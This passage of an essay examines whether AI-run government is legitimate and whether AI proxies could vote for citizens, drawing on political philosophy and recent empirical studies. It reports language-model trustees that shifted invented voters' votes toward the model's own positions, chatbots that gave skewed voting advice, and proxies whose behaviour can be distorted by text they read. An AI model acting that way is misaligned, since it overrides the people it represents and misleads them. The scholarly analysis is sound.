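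Danaher also considers using drugs or implants to improve people's memory and reasoning. He proposed this in 2013, but now thinks that even the cleverest humans could not follow systems that work through billions of data points in ways unlike human thought. Another idea is for citizens to record officials. This would help someone prove what happened at a benefits office, but it would not show how an algorithm works.

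That leaves partnership, in which each citizen has an AI assistant to interpret the government's AI. Danaher objects that governments and large companies would still hold the data, that citizens would depend on whoever built their assistants, and that people might simply do as the assistants advised. At the time, teams of humans and computers played the best chess, but top human players could make poor partners because they second-guessed the computer too often. A more speculative version would join human minds to the machines, but Danaher suspects this might do away with the separate individuals whose participation the partnership was meant to preserve.

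AI personal assistants have become common since 2016, when they were still a forecast, so it is easier to imagine a claimant asking one to explain a tax demand. But the claimant would still depend on the assistant, which can only guess at a government's reasons if the government does not disclose them, and may have no way to tell a good guess from a bad one. Danaher favors combining review and enhancement, though he is not very confident that this will happen in time. He does not conclude that governments should give up algorithms, since the gains may sometimes justify the loss.

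### Whether opacity makes a decision illegitimate

Danaher's requirement that people understand public decisions is very demanding. Chomanski's *Legitimacy and automated decisions* (2022) proposes a weaker version, in which legitimacy comes in degrees. If people cannot understand a decision or take an informed part in it, that is a reason to consider it less legitimate, but other reasons can outweigh it.

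To show why accuracy might outweigh opacity, Chomanski imagines a queen who judges criminal cases. She wants to do justice, but also to keep the nobles' favor and enrich her family, and she tends to give harsher verdicts when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. A court sage begins to advise her without ever explaining her reasoning. Independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts have become more accurate, which most defendants would welcome. If the queen instead developed an instinct for guilt that was even more accurate but that she could not put into words, that would also be an improvement. The auditors then discover that the sage, deciding alone, would be as accurate as the queen with her instinct, so the queen defers to the sage whenever they disagree. Chomanski sees no good reason to accept the queen's unexplained judgment but object to the sage's.

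Human judges are also less transparent than they seem. Chomanski cites research in which judges setting bail listed a complex set of considerations, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. It is therefore fairer to compare opaque software with judges like these than with a judge who knows and states her real reasons.

The research is a good answer to anyone who idealizes human decisions, but the story of the queen proves less than it seems to, because the queen already has the right to judge. The sage's accuracy is a reason for the queen to listen, but the verdict binds the defendant because the queen gave it. If the sage dismissed the queen and issued verdicts herself, Estlund's question would apply again. A judge's stated reasons are also useful even when they are not the real ones, because a higher court can check whether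 the evidence supports them and overturn the verdict if it doesn't.

Chomanski also describes a town that holds a public consultation, open to everyone, in a place that people can reach only by helicopter. Publishing an algorithm is similar if people need expensive training to understand it, particularly since the people it judges are often poor. Most voters won't make the effort, because one vote rarely changes anything and they don't expect the system to judge them. Chomanski concludes that voters may have little to lose from opaque algorithms, since they already know so little about how their governments decide. This underrates the help voters get from others. Few people read tax law, but a lawyer, a journalist or an opposition party can read it for them. Voters lose that help when nobody can understand a decision.

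In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) distinguish seeing how an algorithm works from understanding why its decision is correct, and argue that the second does more for fairness and for people's ability to contest decisions. Someone refused a loan guarantee learns more from hearing that the income limit is $50,000 and that she earns $60,000 than from a diagram of the software. Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* that the public at large must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it, which opaque systems could make impossible. Both papers suggest that Danaher's premise should require public reasons for decisions, which a government might be able to give without making all its software understandable.

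Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, goes further and denies that opacity is wrong in itself. Opacity makes a government less legitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties that rulers owe the public. A minister who conceals her reasons for closing a hospital, for example, may be denying patients a hearing that she owes them. Volkov argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant way. The usual standards of legitimacy would therefore apply to them with less force, and opponents of algocracy would need new grounds for their objections.

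Volkov is probably right that opacity does harm by breaching duties and violating rights. Most people don't mind that they cannot follow the software that times traffic lights. The claim that algorithms are not bound by those duties is less of a problem for Danaher than it looks, because an agency that uses software still has its own duties. A benefits office that owes claimants an explanation still owes it after buying a program that gives none. Volkov's point applies fully only where no human authority remains above the system, and that case is not reassuring, because people would live under a ruler that owed them nothing.

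Neither critic refutes a narrower version of Danaher's argument, which is that opacity undermines legitimacy when it prevents those in power from giving people the reasons and the hearing they owe them. A government could avoid this problem by using a system that gave good explanations of its decisions, so anyone who thinks AI rule would be illegitimate even then needs a different argument.

### A kind ruler nobody can contest

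The political philosopher Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) is about an old tradition of thought that defines freedom by contrast with slavery. Pettit thinks a slave whose kind master never interferes is still plainly unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, freedom requires more than the absence of interference. Pettit calls the slave's condition domination, which means being subject to a power that could interfere at will, whether or not it does.

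Governments interfere with people by taxing and punishing them. Pettit does not count this as domination if the people affected control the interference. In *On the People's Terms* (2012) he gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard and tells them to return it only at a day's notice. If the friend refuses to return the key that evening, they are interfering, but on terms that the drinker set and can end.

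Elections provide some of this control over a government, but they can leave an outvoted group at the mercy of the majority. Pettit therefore stresses contestation. People need some basis for challenging a decision, usually access to the reasons for it. They also need a way to make the challenge heard and an impartial forum that can change the result.

An AI that set a country's health budget wisely for twenty years, and that nobody could challenge, would be like a kind master. Even if its reasoning were completely open and every decision were right, citizens would still depend on the system continuing to behave well for their good hospitals. Supporters of AI government can reply that freedom from domination is one good among several, and that some people would give up some of it for a longer life. But they can no longer argue that good results leave citizens no grounds for complaint.

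Pettit holds that only an agent can dominate people, meaning a person or an organized group, not a system or network. If a welfare program is just a tool, then the ministry or company that controls it dominates the people subject to it. If a governing AI pursued aims of its own, it might count as an agent and dominate people itself. Citizens cannot check the power over them in either case, but the remedy would differ. If the program is a tool, they need control over its owners.

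The legal scholar Michael Livermore argues in The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* that even a perfect algorithm would remove places where people now resist power. Officials argue with their superiors, delay orders they think are wrong, and sometimes respond to a disability claimant's circumstances in ways the rules did not foresee, while software carries out its instructions. Livermore does not think that having a human approve each decision would help much if that person works alone in a cubicle clicking a button. Officials need institutions in which they can argue and refuse. This is a good reason for caution about automating a whole ministry, although the same freedom lets an official delay a just order or turn away a claimant out of dislike. Pettit's demand for an impartial forum is more precise, because it protects people's ability to challenge a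 decision without protecting every official's discretion.

Pettit's argument doesn't rule out all AI-run government. A system that decided license applications would not dominate applicants who could learn the reasons for its decisions, appeal to an independent tribunal, and campaign to have the legislature replace it. These powers would have to work in practice, and they would do little good if using them required abilities no human had.

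### Decisions that need a responsible human

Zeynep Engin and David Hand argue that some decisions should not go to AI even with these protections. In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025) they describe a set of government functions that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, however capable AI becomes. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, a group that includes Hand, set out four criteria. A decision belongs to the core if it:

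- determines someone's fundamental rights;
- uses coercive power;
- has irreversible consequences; or
- needs moral judgment about circumstances that nobody could fully specify in advance.

Their examples include bail decisions, welfare claims and referrals to child protection. In each, a human must take part in the decision itself, not just supervise from a distance or check the result later.

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. Engin and colleagues leave open whether AI lacks these qualities. They argue that such a decision is legitimate only if someone can bear responsibility for it, which includes facing removal or punishment, and if citizens can trace that person's authority back to themselves. Deciding well would not qualify an AI for that role, just as brilliance would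 not entitle a stranger to sign a warrant in a judge's place.

The obvious objection is that people write the rules the AI applies, so its decisions are really theirs. Engin and colleagues answer that the core consists of decisions for which rules written in advance are inadequate. A legislator who never imagined a family's situation has not decided what should happen to that family. This answer works well for moral judgment in unforeseen cases but less well for the other criteria, because a fine for parking in a marked bay is coercive but needs hardly any judgment.

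A more serious objection is that software can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. Engin and colleagues accept this, and even say that a government can fail the public by refusing to use a capable system. But they argue that these advantages improve the decision without making anyone answerable for it. They reject having one AI oversee another for the same reason, since this would add a step to the chain of responsibility but the chain would still not reach a person.

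They also see a paradox in using more capable systems. The better a system performs, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it, and the more likely the official is to defer. Requiring a human signature could then produce officials like the Polish clerks who almost never questioned a recommendation. Such officials would be blamed for decisions they had not really made, and claimants could sue them even though nobody had thought about the case. Engin and colleagues insist that the human role be real and look to institutional design to keep it so, but this is more a goal than a method.

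Some harms appear only across many decisions. Removing one post from a platform seldom threatens anyone's basic rights, but millions of removals can narrow what a whole country gets to discuss. For these harms, Engin and colleagues propose what they call hybrid institutions, rather than requiring a human in every decision. These oversight bodies, designed to keep up with algorithms, would continuously monitor the overall pattern and have the power to correct it.

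The argument's main weakness is that the boundary of the core is unclear. If meeting any one criterion is enough, the core could include most of government, since tax bills and fines are backed by force. Engin and colleagues leave the boundaries in particular fields to later work. Until those are drawn, the argument is more convincing for prison sentences than for the many small decisions that agencies make each day.

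### A correct refusal that nobody can question

A welfare claim shows where these arguments differ. Suppose the law grants a disability benefit to people who cannot work more than 15 hours a week. An AI system examines a claimant's medical and employment records and finds that she can work 25. She receives a refusal that gives no reasons. No official can explain it or reopen the case, and she has no right of appeal. Real automated welfare systems have made serious mistakes, but this one has made none, so an instrumentalist would find little to object to.

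For Estlund, whether the system's decisions bind people depends largely on how it got its power. If an agency put it in charge simply because it was accurate, the agency committed the expert/boss fallacy. If an elected legislature adopted it after open debate, the refusal might bind the claimant, since he thinks even a somewhat unjust tax law can bind people. He could still doubt that all reasonable citizens would accept a law that ruled out every appeal.

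Danaher would object in both cases, because the claimant cannot understand the decision or take part in it. Chomanski would compare the system with human caseworkers. If they wrongly refused more people and didn't give their real reasons, the system might be the more legitimate choice overall. On Volkov's account, the missing explanation matters only if it violates a right. The claimant may well have a right to reasons from the agency, but if no human authority ran the system, it would be hard to say who had wronged her.

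Suppose the agency sends her a full explanation, with the records showing she can work 25 hours. This answers most of Danaher's objection about understanding, and Volkov's if the agency owed her only reasons. Pettit's objection remains, because she knows what to dispute but has nowhere to dispute it. An independent tribunal with the power to overturn the refusal would largely satisfy Pettit, even if it reviewed her case and upheld the refusal.

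It would not satisfy Engin and colleagues, who count welfare decisions as part of the core and want a person to make the initial decision. If officials wrongly refused five in every hundred eligible people and the system only one, requiring a human to answer for each case would leave four more people in every hundred without money. That seems hard to justify for a routine claim, especially as a tribunal could catch many of the system's errors. Requiring a human decision is easier to justify when the state is deciding whether to take a child from its parents, because a successful appeal a year later cannot give the family that year back.

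## Letting AI cast votes on citizens' behalf

Most objections to a governing AI concern the authority it would hold over people who never chose it. Other proposals leave that authority with citizens and use AI to help them exercise it. Supporters think that democracies rely on elected representatives largely because ordinary people don't have time to study and vote on everything, and that AI proxies could do much of this for them. Whether citizens would then be ruling themselves depends on how closely the proxies' votes matched the ones citizens would have cast.

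### Augmented democracy and the bundling problem

In 2018 César Hidalgo, now a professor at the University of Toulouse, proposed replacing politicians with software agents that each represent one citizen. He called the idea augmented democracy. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) places it between representative and direct democracy, because the agents would let people express a view on individual policies as well as choose representatives. Each citizen would control a separate agent, whereas an AI candidate for mayor is promoted as listening to everyone.

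Hidalgo's target is bundling. Parties offer their policies as packages, so a voter who likes a party's tax plan and dislikes its school plan has to take both or neither. Packages save effort, since comparing two programs is easier than judging hundreds of proposals. But they can also produce policies that most people oppose. Suppose five voters choose between a Red and a Blue party, and each votes for the party they agree with on most issues:

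| Voter | Taxes | Schools | Transport | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Red | Red | Blue | Red |
| B | Red | Blue | Red | Red |
| C | Blue | Red | Red | Red |
| D | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |
| E | Blue | Blue | Blue | Blue |

In Ostrogorski's paradox, the Red party beats the Blue party 3–2, yet on each of three issues, taxes, schools and transport, three of the five voters prefer Blue's policy. Separate votes on the issues would have given the majority what it wanted each time.

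Separate votes can also produce results that don't fit together. A majority could vote for lower taxes one week and for more hospital spending the next, without ever voting to borrow the difference. A party that writes a program has at least some reason to reconcile its promises on tax and spending. Augmented democracy would need another way to do this, such as asking proxies to choose between complete budgets, which would bring back some of the bundling.

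### A referendum in two rounds

The economists Hans Gersbach, of ETH Zurich, and César Martinelli would use proxies without giving them the final vote. They have in mind places such as Switzerland and California, where people vote on many local questions. Martinelli argues in Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* that voters often know little about these questions because the media increasingly concentrate on national politics. The proposal works as follows:

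1. Every citizen has a proxy, which over time learns that person's political views and ethical values.
2. Before a referendum, each proxy studies factual information about the proposal and makes a preliminary choice for its owner.
3. Officials publish the proxies' overall result. It binds nobody, but it gives people something to debate.
4. Citizens then vote digitally and can depart from the choice their proxy made. This second vote decides the referendum.

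Martinelli describes the first round as the counterpart of an informed survey. Suppose polls find that 60% of a town opposes a new water treatment plant, but the proxies, which have processed the engineering reports, vote 55% in favor. That gap would give residents a reason to look at the reports before voting. It could also mean that the proxies had misjudged what residents care about, and residents could not tell which explanation was right from the published result alone.

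How much power the proxies have depends on whether their preliminary choices count when citizens do nothing in the second round. Suppose only 400 of a town's 1,000 voters take part in that round. If officials count only those 400 votes, the town has held an ordinary referendum with advance advice. If the proxies' preliminary choices stand for the other 600, software has cast most of the votes. The Canton of Geneva's *What role should artificial intelligence play in democratic processes?* describes a scenario closer to the second arrangement, in which a proxy tells its owner how it will vote and why, and then votes in the owner's place, although the owner can correct it.

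Critics may also worry that the government would hold a model of everyone's political views, and that people would stop thinking about questions their proxy had already answered. Martinelli replies that electoral authorities could monitor the proxies much as they monitor vote counting, and that people would still make the final decision, in which they could consider their emotions and any facts the proxies had missed. The comparison with vote counting is weak because anyone can check a total by recounting the ballots, and there is no similar way to check a prediction of what someone would have wanted. A proxy also records how its owner would probably vote, which a secret ballot keeps from the state.

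Another of Gersbach's ideas, assessment voting, avoids both difficulties. A random, representative group of citizens votes first, and the public debates the result before everyone else votes. The early result would reflect real choices, and no one would have to hand over a political profile. The group might be no better informed than other voters, but organizers could give its members time and briefings at a small fraction of the cost of doing so for a whole country.

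The two-round proposal is still at an early stage. Gersbach leads a project that will run until 2031, according to the NOMIS Foundation's *Trustworthy AI Voting Assistants and Supported Democracy*. The researchers plan to build a voting adviser that can explain its recommendations, and to test "voting twice" in experiments and, where possible, in Swiss referendums.

### Schneier and Sanders on personal proxies

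The security technologist Bruce Schneier imagines a larger role for proxies than Gersbach and Martinelli do. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), he wrote that ballots lose information because they reduce a person's detailed views to a choice among a few candidates or parties. An AI on someone's phone could learn those views and vote continually in that person's name. Schneier developed the idea with the AI researcher Tantum Collins and called it science fiction at the time.

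Two years later, Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote that letting AI vote for citizens was quickly becoming technically feasible. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from their book *Rewiring Democracy*, describes several degrees of delegation. A proxy might only advise its owner on ballot questions. It might instead vote when the owner's past choices clearly indicated a position, and otherwise ask. In the most radical version, millions of proxies would form a legislature, debate bills and vote on them, consulting each owner on the issues that person cared about most.

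The main attraction is flexibility. Most ballot measures allow only a yes or a no, so a popular idea can fail because of one badly worded clause and then wait years for another chance. Voters with proxies could amend a measure and try again, as legislators do with bills, and could decide hundreds of questions instead of a handful. Proxies might also make voting more equal, since poorer people tend to vote less, but only if everyone had an equally good one. Schneier and Sanders expect proxies to appear first outside government. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025), for example, proposes using them to express shareholders' preferences.

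Schneier and Sanders warn that a proxy might misunderstand its owner, favor the views of the company that built it, or be hacked. Text that a proxy reads while researching a question can also distort its behavior, a weakness that Gudiño-Rosero studied in AI systems for group deliberation. A proxy may also extrapolate wrongly from one kind of question to another. Schneier and Sanders propose that the proxy guess its owner's answers and check them with the owner. These checks would show the owner how reliable the proxy is and help determine how often it should ask.

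Schneier and Sanders worry most that people would lose the habit of democracy. Better prediction would not solve this, because people form their political preferences partly by arguing with others. A proxy could predict exactly what someone thinks of a new bridge today and still miss what that person would have thought after a neighbor explained that the bridge would cut off her shop. If people also came to believe their proxy's account of their views, they would eventually hold the views it had wrongly attributed to them. For now, Schneier and Sanders want AI to increase people's involvement in politics, which fits the advisory version much better than the legislature of proxies.

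### The jury theorem and shared mistakes

The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, seems to support frequent mass voting. It concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter is more likely than not to choose correctly, and voters' errors are independent, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches certainty.

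For an odd number of voters *n*, each right with probability *p*, the probability of a correct majority is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

over every *k* greater than *n*/2, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. With 101 voters who are each right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 1,001 such voters the figure exceeds 99.9%. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each of the 101 voters is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time.

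AI proxies could improve a vote by bringing in more people and by giving each vote a better factual basis. But they could also destroy the independence between votes that Condorcet's jury theorem requires. If each proxy is right 55% of the time, but all of them run on one model and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 55% of the time, whether there are 101 proxies or a million.

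Errors that the proxies only partly share also limit how accurate the vote can be. Suppose the model's own assumptions decide every proxy's vote on one question in five, and the proxies vote independently on the other four. If the model and the individual voters are each right 55% of the time, even an enormous vote will be right only about 91% of the time.

A proxy that copied its owner perfectly would be as independent as its owner, so shared errors come from the gaps that a model fills in for itself. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this from a public website where AI agents interview their users and then join debates for them. When agents wrote opinions from what they remembered about their users, the opinions in a debate had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means complete similarity. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average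 was 0.649, though only 33 opinions came from such interviews. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase.

Using different models may not solve the problem. Some users of the website brought agents they hosted elsewhere, which probably ran on a wider range of models, but those agents' opinions were just as similar. Asking one model repeatedly doesn't help much either. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy*, Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 predict the votes of thousands of Americans, five times each. It gave the same answer all five times for more than 99% of them, so taking the majority answer didn't correct its mistakes.

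Human voters are not independent either, since they watch the same news and talk to one another, so the theorem overstates the reliability of ordinary elections. Proxies would make this problem worse only if they shared more errors than their owners do. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer. Whether a bridge will shorten journeys is partly a factual question, but whether shorter journeys are worth the loss of a meadow depends on what people value. On questions of the second kind, a proxy should be judged mainly by whether it votes as its owner would.

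### How well proxies predict people's choices

Hidalgo tested this with Jairo Gudiño-Rosero and Umberto Grandi in a 2024 study. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, a website showed volunteers pairs of proposals from the programs of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro, and asked which they preferred. The data covered 8,719 choices by 267 people among 67 proposals. The researchers trained six large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on data from half of the participants. They then used each model to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

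The best model was right about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In 21 of 24 comparisons, the models beat the rule that left-wing people always prefer Lula's proposals and conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. When both proposals came from the same candidate, so that party loyalty was no guide, the models were still right 65% to 77% of the time. This supports Hidalgo's view that party packages hide much of what people want.

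An error rate of 23% is still high for a vote. On a 20-question ballot, the proxy would vote against its owner's wishes four or five times. Some models also changed their answer when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. Swissinfo reported a similar weakness in an ETH Zurich experiment, where the order of projects on a list influenced the AI's choices. Gudiño-Rosero, Grandi and Hidalgo concluded that language models were not ready for use in a full system of augmented democracy.

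The models in the study are now old, and they knew only a few facts about each person. A later project gave its models much more information, from long interviews with more than 1,000 people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) reports that the resulting proxies were 85% accurate on a general social survey, relative to how consistently people repeat their own answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked again, a score of 85% means the proxy matches their original answer about 68% of the time. This is a fair way to score a proxy, since no software could predict people's answers much better than their own earlier answers do, but the score is higher than the share of votes the proxy would get right.

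Qi and colleagues gave Claude and a smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1, short profiles of Americans who had voted in the presidential elections of 2012, 2016 and 2020, and compared the models' predictions with the votes those people reported. For the 5,141 voters in the 2020 sample, both models named the right candidate about 85% of the time. A referendum would probably be harder to predict. The profiles included each voter's ideology, which is a strong clue in a contest between a Democrat and a Republican but less useful in a vote on water rates. The models were also trained after the elections were over, which would not be true of a new referendum.

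Models can estimate a total well even when they get many individuals wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the Brazilian study, a random 5% of participants accounted for only about 30% of the variation in the whole group's preferences among the proposals. Adding a model's predictions for some of the other participants raised this to about 75%. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) found that simulated totals for the 2021 Czech parliamentary election were about as accurate as late opinion polls. That may be accurate enough for polling, but it is a poor defense of a binding vote, because each citizen is entitled to have their own vote cast correctly.

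### How unequal accuracy can reverse a result

Errors don't always cancel out, and they may affect some groups more than others. All six models in the Brazilian study predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and people with a college education better than people without one. An example with assumed numbers shows why this matters. A town of 1,000 voters contains two groups, and its proxies understand one group better than the other:

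| Group | Voters | Really in favor | Proxy accuracy | Proxy votes in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 270 (45%) | 80% | 282 (47%) |
| Second | 400 | 260 (65%) | 60% | 212 (53%) |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 530 (53%) | 72% | 494 (49.4%) |

In the first group, the proxies correctly vote yes for 80% of the 270 supporters, or 216 people, and wrongly vote yes for 20% of the 330 opponents, or 66 people. The same calculation gives 156 correct and 56 mistaken yes votes in the second group. The measure therefore fails with 49.4% of the vote, although 53% of the town supports it.

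The cause is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, not the overall error rate. If the proxies were 72% accurate for everyone, they would report 51.3% in favor, and the measure would pass. Random errors shrink a group's margin (its distance from 50%) to 2*a* − 1 times its true size, where *a* is the proxies' accuracy for that group. The first group keeps 60% of its margin and the second only 20%, so a vote in the first group in effect counts three times as much as a vote in the second. No one would have chosen this weighting, and the overall accuracy figure would not reveal it.

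Real errors can also lean in one direction. Qi and colleagues found that Claude exaggerated the differences between groups. It made the gap between men's and women's votes about three times too large, and it underestimated men's support for the Democrat by 8.5 to 10.6 points in each of the three elections. In 2020 both models overestimated Native Americans' support for the Democrat by almost 14 points, though that sample contained only 89 people. Claude's estimate for the whole electorate was never off by more than 3.1 points, so someone who checked only the total would have missed these errors.

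The obvious remedies worked badly. When the researchers told Claude not to underrepresent the preferences of a voter's racial or ethnic community, its error for Native Americans in 2020 roughly doubled, to almost 26 points. Leaving gender out of the profiles cut its largest error for a gender group by 42%, but leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by about 40%. Designers could not rely on a simple rule about which facts to withhold. They would have to test the effects on each group, and they could still miss a group they had not thought to measure.

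### Chatbots as voting advisers

People are already asking AI how to vote. Erikson (2026), in *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*, reports that nearly 5% of voters had done so before the United Kingdom's local elections in May 2026, and that one in ten Dutch citizens planned to before their parliamentary election in October 2025. The Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before that election and found that they recommended two of the 15 parties far too often and largely ignored the political center. It warned people not to use them for voting advice.

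When the authority repeated the exercise for municipal elections in March 2026, the chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, apparently because they had less information about the local parties. This is a problem for Gersbach and Martinelli, who hope that proxies will help most with local questions that the media neglect, because a proxy that learns from public sources will tend to have the least information about the same questions as its owner.

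A larger test in Germany had more encouraging results. In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) told Google's Gemini 3 Flash what 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election thought about taxes, immigration and climate change, and how much they cared about each. They compared its advice with a standard formula that picks the party closest to a voter's views, giving more weight to the issues the voter cares about. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for just under 70% of people.

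If these voters had followed Gemini's advice, just over half would have switched to a party closer to their views on the three issues, and about 12% to one further away. The benefit was 43% larger for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most. This is a point in favor of AI advice, because conventional voting-advice websites mainly attract people who already follow politics.

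But Gemini also recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of voters, compared with just under 20% under the formula, and the left-wing Die Linke to about 2%, compared with 5%. When it erred, Gemini usually recommended a different party on the same side of politics. Atkinson and Saproza could not establish the cause, which might lie in the training data or in how Gemini judged the parties' positions. Three issues are too few to determine which party someone should support, and the formula is itself only an approximation. Still, a shift of nine or ten points would change who governs in many elections, and it would happen automatically if Gemini were casting the votes.

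In March 2026 Brazil's electoral court banned chatbots from giving voting advice. Erikson thinks the ban excessive and would prefer independent audits, since chatbots can explain politics to people who would never read a party program. The German results support that view for chatbots that only give advice. An audit could find a bias like Gemini's by making the same comparison with a published formula, and voters who heard about it could ignore the advice. A proxy with the power to vote would need to meet a higher standard, because its owner might never see the recommendation.

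### Delegates and trustees

Even a perfectly informed proxy would need a rule for what to do when its owner seemed mistaken. Political theorists distinguish between delegates, who vote as the people they represent would, and trustees, who use their own judgment about what is best. In 1774, Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol that a representative should act as a trustee, and that one who gave up his judgment to please them would betray them.

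In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had four language models act as delegates and as trustees for 100 invented American voters. As a delegate, a model predicted how each person would vote, while as a trustee it estimated how good a yes or a no would be for that person. In one version, the trustee scored each option from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods, and the researchers added up the scores after deciding how much the later periods should count.

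That last choice can determine the vote, even when the proxy's beliefs about its owner stay the same. Suppose a model scores a new fuel tax at 40 in each of the first two periods and 60 in each of the other four, and scores rejecting the tax at 50 throughout. If all periods count equally, the tax wins 320 to 300. If each period counts half as much as the one before, the tax loses, about 88 to 98.

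On disputed questions, trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted closer than delegates did to the model's own position, the one it took when it had no voter to represent. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% under delegates to 92% under trustees. The effect was largest for invented Republicans, whose votes agreed with the model's own position 19% of the time under delegates and 62% under trustees. For Democrats, agreement fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. Votes cast for low-income voters also shifted much more than those cast for high-income voters.

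Trustees did move closer to expert opinion where experts largely agree, for example on vaccination and reducing carbon emissions. Fulay and colleagues see this as a possible benefit. But the models' own positions matched the experts' on all of these topics, so the experiment cannot show whether the trustees judged voters' interests well or followed the same pull toward the model's opinions. The voters were also invented, so nobody could ask them whether the trustees had served them well.

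A trustee proxy votes for what its owner ought to want. If most proxies ran on a few companies' models, those models' judgments would decide public policy under the appearance of a popular vote, which is the problem personal proxies were supposed to avoid. Some people might knowingly choose a trustee, as they might choose a financial adviser who sometimes overrules them. But a country that assigned trustees to everyone would be committing what Estlund calls the expert/boss fallacy, by assuming that better judgment gives the trustee a right to decide for others.

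### Whether people would correct their proxies

Almost every version of the proposal relies on citizens to notice and correct mistakes. On the debate website that Low and colleagues run, users can easily edit or withdraw anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the recent action most likely to have misrepresented them. Yet only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions ever revised one. Perhaps the others were satisfied, or perhaps they didn't care enough about debates that decided nothing. The low figure is still a reason for caution about any referendum that treats silence as agreement.

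When a user corrected an agent, the correction usually changed what the agent wrote in future debates, but the site could not apply it to similar debates the agent had already joined. In a system of binding votes, some of the measures the agent had voted on would already be law by the time the user corrected it.

Schneier and Sanders suggest that proxies should ask citizens for their views when unsure. This would catch some errors before a vote, but it would work best for people who answered. If proxies had the same weaknesses as the models in Brazil, they would need to ask conservatives and people without degrees most often. People in these groups who were too busy to reply would either go unrepresented or have a vote cast for them based on a guess, and those guesses would be the least reliable.

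## How automated referendums could let a majority oppress a minority

Better proxies would make referendum results more accurate, but not necessarily fairer to the people who lost. If every proxy voted exactly as its owner wished, a majority that wanted to close a minority's schools would get its way more reliably than before. Long before anyone could automate a vote, political writers feared both mob rule, in which a hasty majority acts on passing anger and may regret it within weeks, and rule by a settled majority that calmly wins every vote and may never regret what it does.

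Tocqueville gave an example of majority tyranny in a footnote, which appears in EDSITEment's *Tyranny of the Majority* (2018), a lesson from the US National Endowment for the Humanities. The War of 1812 was very popular in Baltimore, and when a newspaper there opposed it, a crowd broke its presses and attacked its office. The militia ignored a call for help. Officials put the journalists in jail for their own safety, but the crowd broke in that night, killed one of them and left the others for dead. A jury acquitted the attackers.

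Tocqueville's other example comes from Pennsylvania, where free Black residents paid taxes and had a legal right to vote, but he saw none of them at the polls. A local man told him that they stayed away because they feared mistreatment, and that magistrates did not feel strong enough to protect them against the majority's prejudice. A delay of a few days, which might have saved the journalist in Baltimore, would not have helped Black Pennsylvanians, because the prejudice against them was lasting.

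### Madison on factions and delay

In *The Federalist 10* (1787), Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens whose shared passion or interest works against other people's rights or the community's lasting interests. He thought free people would always form factions, most often over property. When factions make laws, they also act as judges in their own case. Debtors and creditors both have a say in a law about debts, and a majority saves money by shifting taxes onto a minority.

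Madison thought a majority faction could be stopped only by keeping most people from sharing the same harmful motive at the same time, or by making it hard for them to act on it together. He thought a small direct democracy could do neither, but a large republic could do both because it has elected representatives and many different interests. He admitted that representatives might betray the people who elected them, and he relied mainly on size. In a large country, a majority is less likely to share a motive for harming others, and people who do share one have trouble finding out how many others do.

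An automated referendum would remove the representatives and weaken the protection that comes from a country's size. Software that predicts everyone's votes could show the supporters of a harsh measure that they were a majority before any of them had spoken to a neighbor. A large country would still contain many interests, so some of this protection would remain. It would be weakest in towns and villages, where one group can easily outnumber the rest. Gersbach and Martinelli hope proxies will be most useful in local votes, where Madison's argument gives the most reason to worry.

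Madison had a different remedy for hasty majorities. In *Federalist, no. 63* (1788), he argued that when passion or "the artful misrepresentations of interested men" had misled the public, a senate could hold up a measure until people had time to think again. He believed a senate would have kept the Athenians from condemning citizens to drink hemlock one day and putting up statues to them the next. But it would only delay the majority, since the public's considered view would still win in the end.

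Madison also warned that although a large republic is less prone to sudden passions than a small one, its people may stay misled for longer once organized interests have misled them. This fits modern campaigns rather well, and a delay of a few weeks might be too short to help in such cases.

### Tocqueville on who carries out the majority's orders

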